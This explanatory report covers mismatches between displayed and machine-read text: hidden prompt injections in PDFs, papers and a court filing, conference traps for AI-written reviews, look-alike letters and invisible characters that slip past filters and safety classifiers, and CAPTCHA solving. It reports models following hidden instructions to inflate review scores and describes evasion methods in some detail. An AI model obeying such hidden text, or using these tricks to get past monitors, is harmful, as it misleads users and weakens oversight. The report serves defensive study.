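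Honest files sometimes have faulty font information, but hidden text is rare. Liu and Ming scanned 4,722 academic papers and found font problems that could change the extracted text in 6.8%, and signs of hidden text in 0.1%. In 5,000 PDFs from the web, they found such font problems in 0.2% and signs of hidden text in 0.5%.

A web page's source file can also hold text that the displayed page doesn't show, such as closed menus, labels for screen readers and developers' comments. *CrackedPDFs* (2026) notes that comments remain in the raw text that a system may pass to a model. Web pages can supply their own fonts, and Xiong, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found in *Invisible Prompts, Visible Threats* that misleading fonts can affect models that browse the web.

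In office files, the difference can come from ordinary formatting. *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models* (Li, 2026) describes a spreadsheet that stores a budget total of 1,000,000 and uses a standard format to display it in thousands. A person sees $1,000, while widely used extraction programs return 1,000,000. Across ten such programs, Li found 19 places in office files where at least one program read content invisible to a person, and 12 where at least one skipped visible content. Each of the four chat assistants and four coding agents in the study gave a misleading answer about at least one document. None of the documents contained hidden instructions, so a filter that looks for instructions would have found nothing.

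Images can change on the way to a model because software often shrinks them. One method replaces each block of pixels with its average. If 0 is black and 255 is white, a block of two black and two white pixels becomes

(0 + 0 + 255 + 255) / 4 = 127.5,

which is plain grey. Fine detail that dominates the full-size picture can vanish this way and leave a pattern that a person hadn't noticed, as happened with the two-layer images of outlined and shaded text.

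How much an image shrinks depends on the model and its settings. According to Stream's *Visual Intelligence in Claude*, Claude 4.7 and later models accept images of up to 2,576 pixels on the longer side, and earlier ones up to 1,568. A 3-pixel stroke in an image 5,152 pixels wide would therefore shrink to 1.5 pixels for the newer models and 0.9 for the older ones. OpenAI lets developers choose how much detail its models receive from a PDF's page images.

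### Extracting the text or looking at the page

Hidden text reaches a model only if the system extracts it. Keuper (2025), in *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications*, put white text and tiny text above the title of a paper and gave the PDF to several programs. ChatGPT and PyMuPDF, a common text-extraction program, picked up both. Google's Gemini picked up neither, apparently because it worked from an image of the page. Mistral OCR returned the hidden text when given the PDF but not when given an image of the same page.

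A system that processes an image of the page gets closer to what a person sees, but Li estimates that this costs about a hundred times as much as extracting the text. Products therefore mix the two methods. OpenAI's developer guide *File inputs* says the company's models receive both text and page images from a PDF, but only text from a Word or PowerPoint file.

A model that receives both a document's text and images of its pages may still be misled by hidden text. In March 2026 Liu and Ming tested seven commercial models through their developer interfaces, using 25 kinds of mismatch between page and text. The documents contained harmless false statements or answers that a person couldn't see. A model failed on a kind of mismatch if it presented the hidden version as the document's content at least once in ten tries. Failures ranged from 12 of the 25 kinds for Gemini 3 to 21 for GPT-5.4.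 In 1,260 control runs without the mismatch, no model gave the false version. OpenAI's interface supplies page images as well as text, so access to the correct picture was evidently not enough to protect GPT-5.4.

The same model could give different results depending on how it was accessed. Gemini 3 failed on 12 kinds of mismatch through the developer interface but on none in the web chat for documents of up to 80 pages. At 120 pages, the web chat failed on 21 kinds. Liu and Ming infer that the web chat switches from page images to extracted text for long documents without telling the user. Anthropic, by contrast, publishes its limit of 100 pages for visual analysis.

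GPT-5.4 failed on 21 kinds through OpenAI's own service and on 17 through Microsoft's Azure cloud, while three Claude models of different sizes failed on the same 15 kinds. These results suggest that the software that prepares a document for the model matters more than the model's ability.

### Requests for praise in research papers

In peer review, researchers judge one another's papers for journals and conferences. Some reviewers have a language model do the reviewing, often against the rules, which gives authors a reason to include text addressed to the model that the reviewer won't see. *Hey, Neurips and ICML*, a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, traces the idea to a November 2024 social media post and a paper from the following month, both intended to expose the weakness.

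In July 2025 *Nikkei Asia* reported that researchers were hiding instructions to AI reviewers in their manuscripts. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (Lin, 2026) catalogued 18 such manuscripts on arXiv, a website where researchers post papers before or alongside formal review. The instructions were in white or microscopic type. Ten asked for a positive review, three asked the model to recommend acceptance and two asked for both. The other three outlined the whole review, including which trivial weaknesses to mention.

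Lin found no examples on four other preprint sites or in published papers. The true number was probably higher, since an author could include a request in the version sent to reviewers and delete it from the public one.

One author planned to withdraw a manuscript. Another defended the request as a trap for reviewers who break the rules by using AI. Lin rejects this defence because all 18 requests favoured the authors, whereas a trap needs only an instruction that exposes the use of AI, such as one to review a different paper. Many of the requests also had nearly identical wording, which suggests that authors copied them from one another, perhaps without much thought.

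The practice has since reached journals. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* (2026) reports that a publisher retracted a paper from a biomechanics journal over a hidden request. It also describes a preprint with a hidden request inside a figure, in tiny type that matched the colour of the graph. Nick Brown, who investigates problems in published research, found it by searching the PDF for the word "Ignore". The preprint was on SSRN, one of the sites where Lin had found no hidden requests a year earlier.

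### Do the requests work?

Keuper had ten models review 1,000 papers submitted in 2024 to ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. Each model reviewed every paper three times: once normally, once with a sentence asking for high scores, and once with a sentence asking for low scores. GPT-5-mini gave scores that favored acceptance to 54% of papers with no request, 100% with the request for high scores, and 0% with the request for low scores. Human reviewers had given such scores 43% of the time.

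For several models, the request for low scores was the better test. Gemini 2.5 Pro already favoured accepting 94% of papers, so a request for praise could raise the figure by only 6 percentage points, but the request for low scores cut it to 0%. Three open models hardly reacted to either request. They were also poor at following the normal instructions, and 56% to 70% of their reviews gave scores that don't exist on the form.

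Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) ran a larger comparison in *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*. They gave 12 models 898 papers from three conferences, with and without a request for a positive review, and used a font that made the request look like a copyright notice. The table shows some of their results for ICLR 2025, where the maximum score is 10. The last column is the product of the first and third.

| Model | Papers scored below 8 without the request | Of these, score rose with the request | Of these, score rose to 8 or more | Share of all papers lifted to 8 or more |
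|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 96.0% | 7.3% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80.5% | 8.8% | 3.8% | 3.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 59.7% | 25.8% | 25.8% | 15.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 13.3% | 74.3% | 62.6% | 8.3% |

Gemini 3 Flash was by far the easiest of these four to sway when it had given a low score, but it rarely gave one. Without any request, it scored 87% of the papers at 8 or more. An author gains little from hiding a request to such a model, and the model's leniency is a bigger problem for the conference. On papers from NeurIPS 2022, which Gemini scored more strictly, the request raised about 29% of all papers to 8 or more.

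GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were much more resistant. Their small increases may partly reflect ordinary variation, since commercial models can give slightly different answers to the same prompt. Claude made fewer criticisms of about 39% of the papers it had scored below 8 when the request was present. Without repeated reviews of the unaltered papers, it's hard to tell how much of this the request caused.

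The reviewer's own instructions matter too. When Lin explicitly asked a model for a negative review, a hidden request for praise made no difference. Hidden requests can also reach a model without a reviewer breaking the rules, because the AAAI conference has begun to produce an official AI review of every paper alongside the human ones.

### ICML turns the gap on reviewers

In 2026 the organisers of ICML, another large machine learning conference, used hidden text to catch reviewers who used language models after agreeing not to. Other reviewers were allowed to use them to understand a paper or polish their writing. According to *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026), the organisers compiled 170,000 phrases, drew two at random for each paper and added a hidden instruction to the PDF telling a model to include both in its review. In tests shortly before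 the submission deadline, most models complied more than 80% of the time.

The organisers found the phrases in 795 reviews by 506 reviewers who had agreed to the ban. A person checked every case, partly to make sure the reviewer wasn't simply reporting the hidden text. Of these reviewers, 398 were reviewing as a condition of submitting their own work, and the conference rejected the 497 papers linked to them.

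Random phrases make a false accusation very unlikely. Suppose an honest review happens to contain *k* of the *N* phrases. The chance that both phrases drawn for that paper are among them is

(*k* / *N*) × ((*k* − 1) / (*N* − 1)).

If a review contains eight of the 170,000 phrases, the chance of falsely flagging it is about one in 500 million. If all of the roughly 53,000 reviews under the ban contained eight, the chance of even one false flag would be about 0.0001. The organisers published the same overall figure, though eight is only illustrative. The method doesn't depend on a theory of how people write, because the phrases are drawn at random.

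An earlier test supports this. In *Evaluation of a Method to Detect Peer Reviews*, Rao, Kumar and colleagues applied the approach to about 38,000 human-written reviews and found no false positives.

But the trap missed most use of AI. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the trap flagged about 1.5% of the reviews under the ban. In an anonymous survey after the conference, 22.5% of responding reviewers under the ban admitted using a language model. The survey excluded reviewers the organisers had already caught, and those who answered may not have been typical.

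The two figures measure different behaviour. If a model obeys the instruction 80% of the time, a 1.5% detection rate implies that reviewers uploaded the PDF and copied the answer in about 1.9% of reviews. The method misses reviewers who paste only their draft review into a chatbot to improve the wording, because the draft doesn't contain the hidden instruction. Polishing text was the most common use that reviewers under both policies reported. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that the method may catch only the most careless reviewers, and that it was public knowledge for almost the whole review period.

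### Objections at NeurIPS

The NeurIPS conference adopted a similar trap. Its rules let reviewers use chatbots for background research but forbid them to upload the confidential papers. According to The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026), the hidden instructions told models to use phrases such as "The claims of the paper".

Sören Auer, a computer scientist at Leibniz University Hannover, objected that a trap that presumes bad faith damages the trust peer review depends on. The trap had also led him to reject a paper unfairly at first. He sometimes converts PDFs to Word documents, which made some of the hidden instructions visible in the first paper he reviewed, and he thought the authors had written them. He withdrew his objection to the paper only after finding hidden instructions in a second one and reading about them online.

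Sara Atito, an AI researcher at the University of Surrey, found the same instruction in all four papers she reviewed and in the conference's copy of her own paper. She said the method was poor and that reviewers were being blamed for wider problems in the system.

The organisers replied that they couldn't discuss the instructions in detail without making them less effective. They said they were telling every reviewer who noticed the text not to penalise the paper. But a reviewer who marks a paper down without contacting them would never learn of the mistake. Nihar Shah, who led the ICML effort and shared its method with NeurIPS, said researchers had given the approach "overwhelming support" because they were tired of reviews copied from AI.

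The objection about trust is a matter of values, but Auer's mistake is a practical problem. The false-positive rate published for ICML, 0.0001, covers honest reviewers whose wording triggers the test, but not authors who lose marks because a reviewer found the organisers' text and blamed the authors for it. A screen reader could also read the instruction aloud to a blind reviewer who has broken no rule.

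### A hidden message to a court

In late July 2026, a man representing himself in a Connecticut lawsuit filed documents containing white text in 3-point type. Koebler (2026) reports in *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing* that he used the text to tell any AI model reviewing the documents to agree with them. The court, which doesn't use AI to process documents, found the text because the pages had unusual gaps. The court said the text remained "fully legible to any software that reads the document’s text" (quoted in Berman, 2026, *Court Sanction for Plaintiff’s Use of Prompt-Injection*).

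On 6 August, Judge Walter Spader Jr. punished a man for aiming a prompt injection at a court. Bush and Gray (2026) write in *AI Prompt-Injection Hacking Creates Emerging Legal Risks* that they believe this is the first such US decision. Holland & Hart's *Hidden in Plain Sight* says the judge barred the man from filing electronically but let him continue on paper. The penalty also prevents him from hiding instructions in a text layer, because paper has none.

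Spader objected to the secrecy, not to the use of AI in preparing a case, which he thought could help people who can't afford a lawyer. A filing addresses both the court and the opposing party, and the opposing party can't answer a message it can't see. Scott Schlegel, a judge in Louisiana, had made a similar point a year earlier. In a warning that Techdirt quotes, he said the adversarial system is in trouble if one party can send guidance to a court's software without the judge seeing it.

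The man told Koebler that he had been auditing the court. He argued that the instruction would expose any use of AI and would otherwise go unnoticed. But the court, which used no AI, found it anyway. Lin's answer to the researchers who wrote the 18 manuscripts also applies here, since the man could have asked for a harmless marker, as ICML did, instead of agreement.

### Was solving the sixth problem a mistake?

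In these cases, someone wanted a model to act on text that other people couldn't see. The algebra quiz that Howard described in November 2026 is harder to judge. He made two versions of a quiz that looked identical on the page, with five problems and an optional challenge. The text layer of the second version contained several additions, including a sixth problem:

*t*² − 11*t* + 24 = 0.

It also asked the AI to name its provider and version, to deal with a cryptographic signature, and to repeat a phrase from the film *The Shining*. Howard gave each version to Claude and to OpenAI's coding assistant Codex and asked for a complete worked answer sheet.

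With the second version, both factored the extra equation into (*t* − 3)(*t* − 8) = 0 and correctly answered 3 and 8. Both ignored the other hidden requests and mentioned that the sixth problem wasn't part of the visible quiz. Claude explained that it had included the problem for completeness. Howard ran each test only once, so the result shows that this can happen but not how often.

Howard considers it a failure because text from an untrusted file added to the job the user assigned. The user asked for answers to the quiz, which had five numbered problems on the page. A harmless addition works the same way as a harmful one, so an assistant that accepts extra algebra might also accept an extra payment on an invoice.

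There is also a case for using the hidden text, as the assistants did. The user asked for a complete answer sheet, and someone using a screen reader might have encountered six problems. Stored text that the page doesn't show is often useful. For example, a searchable scan usually has an invisible layer of recognized text behind the picture, and image descriptions are written for people who can't see the images. A model that ignored all invisible text would lose this information. Claude and Codex used the hidden text, but they told the user where it came from and didn't follow the instructions addressed to them.

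Researchers' definitions of failure differ on this point. Li counts an attack as successful only if the answer adopts the misleading version without noting a discrepancy, so neither answer sheet would count. Liu and Ming count cases in which the model treats hidden text as part of the document, but not cases in which it only warns about the text. Both answer sheets would probably count under their definition, because the assistants warned about the problem and then solved it.

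The displayed figure can also be the wrong one to report. If the heading of Li's budget column says "thousands of dollars", the displayed $1,000 and the stored 1,000,000 mean the same amount, and a model that reports a budget of $1,000 is wrong. Without that heading, a person who approves the budget has agreed to $1,000. In either case, an answer that gives both figures lets the user find out which one is right.

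Such a note protects the user only if someone reads it before acting on the answer. A teacher who reads the note can cross out the sixth solution. But when software ranks job applicants or approves invoices automatically, there may be nobody to read it, so the system needs a rule set in advance for cases where the page and the text differ.

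## How do look-alike letters and split words get past filters?

A filter can miss a word that contains a look-alike letter or an invisible character, even though people read it easily. Both tricks are older than chatbots. Look-alike letters drew attention early on in web addresses, where they deceive people instead of programs.

### Look-alike web addresses

On 7 April 2000, someone published a false story that a buyer was about to pay twice the market value for PairGain Technologies. The page imitated the Bloomberg news service, and PairGain's shares rose 31% before falling sharply. A careful reader could have noticed that the page's address was just a number.

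In *The Homograph Attack*, Gabrilovich and Gontmakher (2002) warned about a plan to allow web addresses in all the world's alphabets. A hoaxer could then register "bloomberg.com" with a Russian о, and even a careful reader would see nothing wrong. They demonstrated this by registering a look-alike of microsoft.com that contained the Russian letters с and о. They thought a ban on mixing alphabets would block some useful names, so they suggested that browsers could instead highlight words that mix alphabets, or compare each address with registered names that look the same.

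Browsers now do something similar. The internet's naming system was built for basic Latin characters, so software converts other addresses into a code that begins with "xn--" and normally converts them back for display. Google's published policy for Chrome is to leave the code visible if one part of an address mixes Latin, Cyrillic or Greek letters. A fake "apple.com" with one Cyrillic а therefore appears as "xn--pple-43d.com".

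This check fails if every letter comes from the same foreign alphabet. In *Phishing with Unicode Domains*, Zheng (2017) described registering a name made of five Cyrillic letters that Chrome, Firefox and Opera all displayed as "apple.com". Google changed Chrome within three months of his report. Chrome now shows the code if every letter in a Cyrillic name looks like a Latin one and the address has an ending, such as .com, that few Cyrillic sites use. It can also show a full-page warning if a name looks like that of a popular site.

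Firefox's developers declined to make the same change in 2017. Mozilla's *IDN Display Algorithm* argues that the registries that manage web addresses should stop their customers from imitating one another, and that browsers should not treat non-Latin scripts as second-class. Under Chrome's rule, even an honest роса.com would appear as code, because every letter of "роса", the Russian word for dew, looks like a Latin letter.

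None of these fake names works on a password manager, which fills in a password only when the address exactly matches the stored one. But a filter that matches characters this strictly misses words that a person can easily read.

### Why letters that look the same have different code points

The Unicode Consortium says alphabets share letter shapes because of common ancestry, borrowing and coincidence, since a simple line or circle could have become a letter many times.

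Giving each shared shape a single code point would remove many homoglyphs, but Whistler (2023) argues that it would cause more problems than it solved. It would clash with older encodings that keep the alphabets apart, and it would make capitals hard to convert to small letters. The small form of B is b in Latin, β in Greek and в in Cyrillic. If the three capitals shared a code point, a program would have to work out the alphabet from the context to change the case. One standard for mobile phones did merge Greek capitals with the Latin ones they resemble, but it had no small Greek letters.

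### What a swap does to a filter

The simplest filters compare text with a list of words. Each of the first four letters in "paper" has a Cyrillic look-alike, so the word can be written in 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 ways that look alike. A list that contains only the normal spelling misses the other 15. There are also more than a hundred invisible characters, and putting one of them into one of the four gaps between the letters gives over 400 more versions. Instead of listing every version, software can convert look-alikes to a standard form, using tables such as those in the Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2026).

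A classifier, a model trained to sort text into categories, doesn't need an exact match, but swapping in a look-alike letter changes the tokens it receives. The small tokenizer built earlier from "paper", "pan", "her" and "per" makes "paper" one token. If a Cyrillic а replaces the Latin a, the tokenizer has no joins for that letter's two bytes, so it cuts the word into four tokens: "p", one for each byte, and "per". The classifier may have learned a lot about the token for "paper" but nothing about this sequence.

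*Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (Creanga and Dinu, 2026) measured the effect of look-alike letters on a detector of AI-written text built on RoBERTa, a language model from 2019. With 5% of the characters replaced by look-alikes, about 15 per text, the detector missed 13% of the AI-written texts. With 20% replaced, it missed 41%, and replacing more made no difference. NFKC, a standard form of Unicode normalization, did not help because it doesn't convert letters from one alphabet to another. Converting the look-alikes to Latin letters reduced the share missed to 2%.

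The result shows that swaps can disrupt a classifier, but the effect may be larger or smaller on a better one. This detector was poor even on normal text. At its usual setting, it labelled 76.3% of human-written research abstracts as machine-written.

A related test shows that a program can fail without any sign of trouble. Creanga and Dinu used software to pick out the verbs in each text, then replaced 30% of the characters and ran it again. It failed to extract verbs from only 5.2% of the texts, but many of the verbs it returned were different. The paper puts the change at 70%, which overstates it. Its measure divides the verbs found in both versions by all the verbs found in either, and the result was 0.30. If each version has 100 different verbs and *s* of them appear in both, then

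*s* / (200 − *s*) = 0.30,

which gives *s* ≈ 46. About 54% of the verbs had changed.

### When a monitor and its target read differently

Computer security researchers described the general problem long before language models existed. Ptacek and Newsham (1998), in *Insertion, Evasion, and Denial of Service*, studied programs that watch a network for attacks. These programs copy packets, the small units in which data travels, and search them for suspicious text. They have to predict how the receiving computer will interpret the same packets. If they predict wrongly, they can miss an attack.

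Suppose a monitor is searching for the word "lottery". Ptacek and Newsham use the term "insertion" for cases where the monitor accepts a packet that the receiving computer discards. The monitor reads "lotxtery" and finds no match, while the computer drops the x and reads "lottery". In evasion, the monitor discards a packet that the computer accepts, so the monitor reads "lottry" and again finds no match.

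Making the monitor stricter about which packets it accepts reduces insertion but makes evasion easier. The monitor needs to treat each packet as the receiving computer does. Ptacek and Newsham tested four popular commercial monitors, and all four were vulnerable to both kinds of attack.

Sometimes a monitor cannot predict how a computer will read data because it has no information about which operating system the computer runs. When two packets overlapped and contained different data, Windows NT kept the older data, while several other systems kept the newer data in some cases.

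Text filters can fail in the same two ways. An invisible character inside a word works like an insertion, because the filter counts a character that the reader's screen doesn't show. The opposite failure can occur if a filter deletes all the tag characters from its own copy of a message but passes the original to a model that can decode them. If the message consisted entirely of tag characters, the filter would check an empty copy while the model received the full message. Cleaning the text therefore protects the model only if the filter passes on the cleaned copy.

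A sighted person, a screen reader and a model may each interpret a Cyrillic а differently, so a filter that protects all three has no single correct interpretation to use.

The principle matters most when a small filter guards a larger model. Developers may keep filters small so that they can check every message quickly and with little computation. But a small filter has to predict how a more capable model will interpret a message. Published tests show that altered characters can change a small filter's decisions. In *Baszta* (2026), look-alike letters changed 5.5% of a Polish safety classifier's labels, but none after software converted the letters back. The test used only alterations that the researchers could generate, so an attacker who adapted to the defence might do better.

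### Split words in phishing emails

In February 2026, Microsoft found invisible characters splitting words in a large phishing campaign. Kochavi and Wolstencroft (2026), in *ASCII smuggling crosses over from AI prompt injection to phishing evasion*, explain that the company had been searching emails for tag characters to find hidden instructions to AI assistants. The first version of the search also caught harmless emails containing the emoji flags of England, Scotland or Wales, which include tag characters.

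After Microsoft excluded the flags, the search found about 21,000 messages on 8 February and more than 1.3 million the next day. The daily count peaked at 2.37 million on 26 February and fell sharply after 15 May. It dropped to almost nothing every weekend, which suggests scheduled bulk mailing.

The messages that Microsoft examined offered loans and credit to businesses and contained no hidden instructions. The sender had put an invisible tag character inside words such as "funding". The recipient saw the normal word, but a keyword list containing "funding" would not match it, and a tokenizer might split it into "fun", some rare tokens and "ding".

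Microsoft reports that its other defences flagged over 99% of the messages without relying on the tag characters. Some of these defences check the reputation of the sender and the links, or whether the email really comes from the stated address. Disguising a few words did not hide this kind of evidence. The campaign used about 150 sender domains on the first day, with names built from a small set of financial words, and about 92% of its messages in two measured weeks came from a single block of network addresses.

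The figure is a good argument against relying on text alone, but it doesn't show that text filters failed. The other defences included classifiers of an email's wording and a system that uses OCR to read a picture of the message, as a person would. Microsoft doesn't say how many messages each one flagged, and a flagged message may still have reached its recipient. Even if the other defences missed only 1%, that would be about 23,700 messages on the busiest day.

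A chatbot's filter may have much less information to use. If it receives only the user's prompt, it has no sender domain or link to check, so disguising the words hides most of the evidence. The filter could also use other information, such as the account's history, but only if the company running the chatbot provides it.

It's unclear whether the invisible characters helped the sender, since the campaign began without them and continued after they disappeared. ActiveCampaign, the marketing service that delivered the emails, told Microsoft that its checks give the same result with or without such characters. The characters also made the messages easier to find, because ordinary emails rarely contain tag characters outside those three flags.

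### Homework that chatbots misread

Teachers can use the same difference to discourage cheating. In *Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems* (Alexander, Juneja and colleagues, 2026), researchers altered homework questions so that students could still read them but chatbots would answer them wrongly. They assumed that a cheating student would simply copy and paste the question into a chatbot.

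Swapping letters was not enough, because many of the questions came from a well-known textbook and the chatbots still recognized them. When the researchers deleted "rational" from a familiar problem about rational and irrational numbers, the chatbots answered as if the word were still there.

The researchers therefore changed a detail of the problem and wrote the new detail with a look-alike character. In one classic puzzle, the solver must measure four gallons of water with jugs that hold eight, five and three gallons. The researchers replaced the 8 with a character that looks like a 6. A student would read "6-gallon", but Gemini solved the familiar puzzle with an eight-gallon jug.

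They tried this on ChatGPT and Gemini with 69 questions that had no pictures, and eventually got a wrong answer to every one.

| | ChatGPT | Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of attempts | 1.54 | 1.67 |
| Most attempts for one question | 5 | 12 |
| Average number of characters altered | 3.09 | 3.01 |

Since the researchers kept trying until a chatbot failed, these results don't show how often a single altered question would work. Each chatbot also gave a wrong answer at least once when no characters had been altered, so some wrong answers apparently came from the rewording alone. To measure the effect of the look-alikes, researchers would need to compare each reworded question with and without them.

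Alexander and colleagues chose characters that looked readable to them but did not test the questions on students. A student who uses a screen reader might hear the wrong character or nothing at all. A student who retyped the question would give the chatbot the intended number, and one who uploaded a screenshot might too.

### Do stronger models see through look-alikes?

Strong models can often work out what an altered word should be. In one demonstration, Alexander and colleagues changed nearly every character of a familiar problem, making it hard for people to read, but popular chatbots still answered it correctly. Models can use context to recover damaged letters in a familiar sentence, but they can't infer the size of a jug from the rest of the jug puzzle. In that puzzle, the chatbots fell back on the version they knew, much as vision-language models replace an unlikely word with a more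 likely one.

Many words in a harmful request can be predicted from the others, so a capable model may understand the request even when several letters are altered, while a smaller filter trained mostly on normal spelling misses it. If a developer improves the main model but keeps the old filter, this gap can grow, and more disguised text becomes useful to an attacker.

Using a large model as the filter reduces this difference but doesn't remove the problem. Wang and colleagues tested 12 models as moderators of altered Chinese posts, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Across all 12, the alterations raised the miss rate for harmful posts by 6.1 percentage points and the block rate for harmless posts by 4.7 points. Some alterations replaced parts of Chinese characters with similar shapes from other scripts. People could identify all of these characters, but the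 models performed especially poorly on them when they were given as text.

Altering only the words that decided whether a post was harmful reduced accuracy more than altering only the words around them. An attacker can choose which words to alter, so average accuracy on randomly altered text may overstate how well a filter will work.

A filter also usually has to decide at once whether to block a message, whereas a chatbot can ask the user what an odd word means. If the filter blocks every message that mixes alphabets, it will block a Russian message that mentions an English brand name.

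## What has the contest over CAPTCHAs shown?

A CAPTCHA is an automatic test meant to be easy for people and hard for programs. Websites use CAPTCHAs to stop programs from opening accounts, posting spam or copying content in bulk. Most of the reading gaps described so far are side effects of how software stores and displays text, but CAPTCHA designers create a gap on purpose, and attackers try to close it. This contest has run since 1997, so there is a long record of how such gaps change over time.

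### A test built on an unsolved problem

In 1997, programs were submitting huge numbers of web addresses to the search engine AltaVista to get them listed. Andrei Broder and his colleagues made each submitter type the letters in a distorted picture. To make the pictures hard for OCR software to read, they imitated the conditions that scanner manuals warned against. Spam submissions fell by more than 95%.

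Luis von Ahn, Manuel Blum, Nicholas Hopper and John Langford proposed a theory of CAPTCHAs modelled on cryptography in their 2003 paper *CAPTCHA: Using Hard AI Problems for Security*. In cryptography, a code can be safe as long as nobody has a fast way to solve a mathematical problem such as factoring very large numbers. Likewise, a CAPTCHA would be safe as long as nobody could write a program to do a certain task that people find easy.

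"CAPTCHA: Using Hard AI Problems for Security" defined an AI problem as hard if no existing program could solve a share *δ* of its instances within a time *τ*, and if researchers agreed that such a program would be difficult to find. A CAPTCHA had to be a test that most people could pass, and one where any program that passed more often than a set rate *η* could be used to solve the hard problem. Either outcome is useful, because websites can tell people from programs if the test holds, and someone has solved a problem in AI if a program breaks it.

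CAPTCHA stands for "Completely Automated Public Turing test to tell Computers and Humans Apart". "Public" means the designers publish the code and data and keep only each puzzle's random choices secret. An attacker should then have to solve the underlying problem instead of uncovering a secret in the design.

An attacker can also pay people to solve the tests. *COGNITION* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier measurements of services that charged about half a US cent to two cents per test and got 80% to 90% right at the first attempt. Their customers get through without solving any AI problem. At best, a CAPTCHA shows that a person solved the puzzle, but not what the customer plans to do next.

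### The distorted-text era

Researchers soon wrote programs that could pass the first widely used tests. Yahoo used one called EZ-Gimpy, which showed a single distorted English word. A harder version, Gimpy, showed several overlapping words, and users had to type three of them. In 2003, the year the theory appeared, Greg Mori and Jitendra Malik reported a program that passed EZ-Gimpy 92% of the time and Gimpy 33% of the time.

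Reading a distorted word involves finding where each letter begins and ends, and then identifying it. In 2005 Kumar Chellapilla and colleagues at Microsoft compared how well people and programs identified single letters, which don't need to be separated. The programs did as well as people or better under all the common kinds of distortion. People were still better at separating letters, so designers built tests with letters that touched and stray lines that looked like strokes.

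A simple calculation shows how much then depended on separation. If a program separates all the letters correctly with probability *s* and identifies each one with probability *r*, it passes an eight-letter test with probability

*s* × *r*⁸.

If *r* is 0.99, *r*⁸ is about 0.92, so having to identify the letters provides almost no protection. Microsoft wanted programs to pass at most one test in 10,000, which would require an *s* of about 0.0001. In 2008 Jeff Yan and Ahmad Salah El Ahmad reported a program that passed Microsoft's test more than 60% of the time.

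Designers couldn't keep increasing the distortion, because it also made the letters harder for people to read. In 2010 Elie Bursztein and colleagues showed each picture test to three people, and all three gave the same answer only 71% of the time.

In 2014 Google announced that its system for reading house numbers in street photographs could read its own hardest distorted-text CAPTCHAs with 99.8% accuracy. Three years later, Dileep George and colleagues reported that their program passed four kinds of text CAPTCHA 57% to 67% of the time, with far less training than earlier systems needed. Researchers often consider a CAPTCHA broken if a program can pass it even 1% of the time.

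In 2023 Andrew Searles and colleagues had 1,400 people solve 14,000 CAPTCHAs of the kinds popular websites used. They compared the results with other researchers' published figures for programs.

| Test | People's time | People's accuracy | Programs' time | Programs' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted text | 9–15 seconds | 50–84% | Under 1 second | 99.8% |
| Google's picture grid | 15–26 seconds | 81% | 17.5 seconds | 85% |
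| hCaptcha's picture grid | 18–32 seconds | 71–81% | 15 seconds | 98% |

The people and programs didn't solve the same puzzles, so small differences between their results mean little. But programs had gone from being worse than people at reading distorted text to being better, and an instant, perfect answer had come to suggest that a program had given it.

By 2026 an attacker no longer needed a program built specifically to solve CAPTCHAs. *HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested eight general-purpose models, and four read distorted text correctly every time. Others did much worse, including Qwen-Max at 56% and GLM-5V at 42%, so a gap between human and machine reading can close for the best models before it closes for the rest.

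### From text to pictures and behaviour

In December 2014, Google switched to a test that showed many visitors only a box to tick, while software assessed in the background whether they were likely to be human. Visitors the software was unsure about had to pick out, for example, the squares with traffic lights from a grid of photographs.

Picture tests lasted no longer than text tests. *CAPTCHAs in the Agentic Era* (Salman and Bicakci, 2026) reviews earlier results in which programs passed Google's picture test 71% of the time in 2016 and 83% in 2020. In 2025, a program built on a general vision-language model passed 61% of tests across 26 kinds. The paper's own solver, which improves with use, reached 85% and recovered every time a simulated operator altered the pictures. A single measurement can therefore overstate how long a test will last.

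Companies have also moved away from puzzles. In 2018 Google released a version of reCAPTCHA that shows visitors no puzzle and gives the website a score between 0 and 1 based on their behaviour. In 2022 Apple introduced a system in which a visitor's phone or computer provides evidence that the visitor is legitimate. These checks rely on undisclosed rules or trusted hardware instead of a gap between human and machine reading. They depart from the 2003 theory because breaking one needn't solve any problem in AI.

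Song and colleagues tested a simple behaviour check on eight kinds of puzzle. To pass, a solver had to give the correct answer, and the solver's recorded clicks and drags had to fit the intended way of solving the puzzle.

| Model | Correct answer | Correct answer and valid record |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88.0% | 23.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.3% | 45.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.8% | 26.3% |
| Grok 4 | 51.0% | 11.3% |

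The check stopped far more attempts than the puzzles did, and it changed how the models ranked. But these figures cover only models, so they don't measure how many people the check would reject. Someone who uses a keyboard instead of a mouse, for instance, might solve a puzzle in a way its designer didn't expect.

### Puzzles that recent models fail

Wang and colleagues tested seven models from 2025 on 378 puzzles of 18 kinds. The models' average success rate was 42%. It was above 40% on 11 kinds, including picking out an animal and tracing a path, but below 20% on six others, including adding up dice and clicking icons in a given order.

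The 40% line matters because websites usually allow several attempts. If a program passes one puzzle with probability *p*, its chance of passing at least one of *k* independent puzzles is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

With *p* at 40%, three attempts give a 78% chance of success.

On the hard puzzles, models often explained the task correctly and then gave the wrong answer. GPT-5 described how to follow a green path to its end but clicked more than 700 pixels away. In another puzzle, it correctly stated that only the top faces of the dice counted, then added them up to 92 instead of 69. Clearer instructions raised the overall average by only about one percentage point. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) also found in *CaptchaAgent* that exact counting, precise geometry and ordered steps remain hard for agents.

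Designers can use these weaknesses to make CAPTCHAs harder for models. The best models had passed one animal puzzle more than 95% of the time. After Wang and colleagues redesigned it to require counting and precise positions, the models' success rate fell to 0%.

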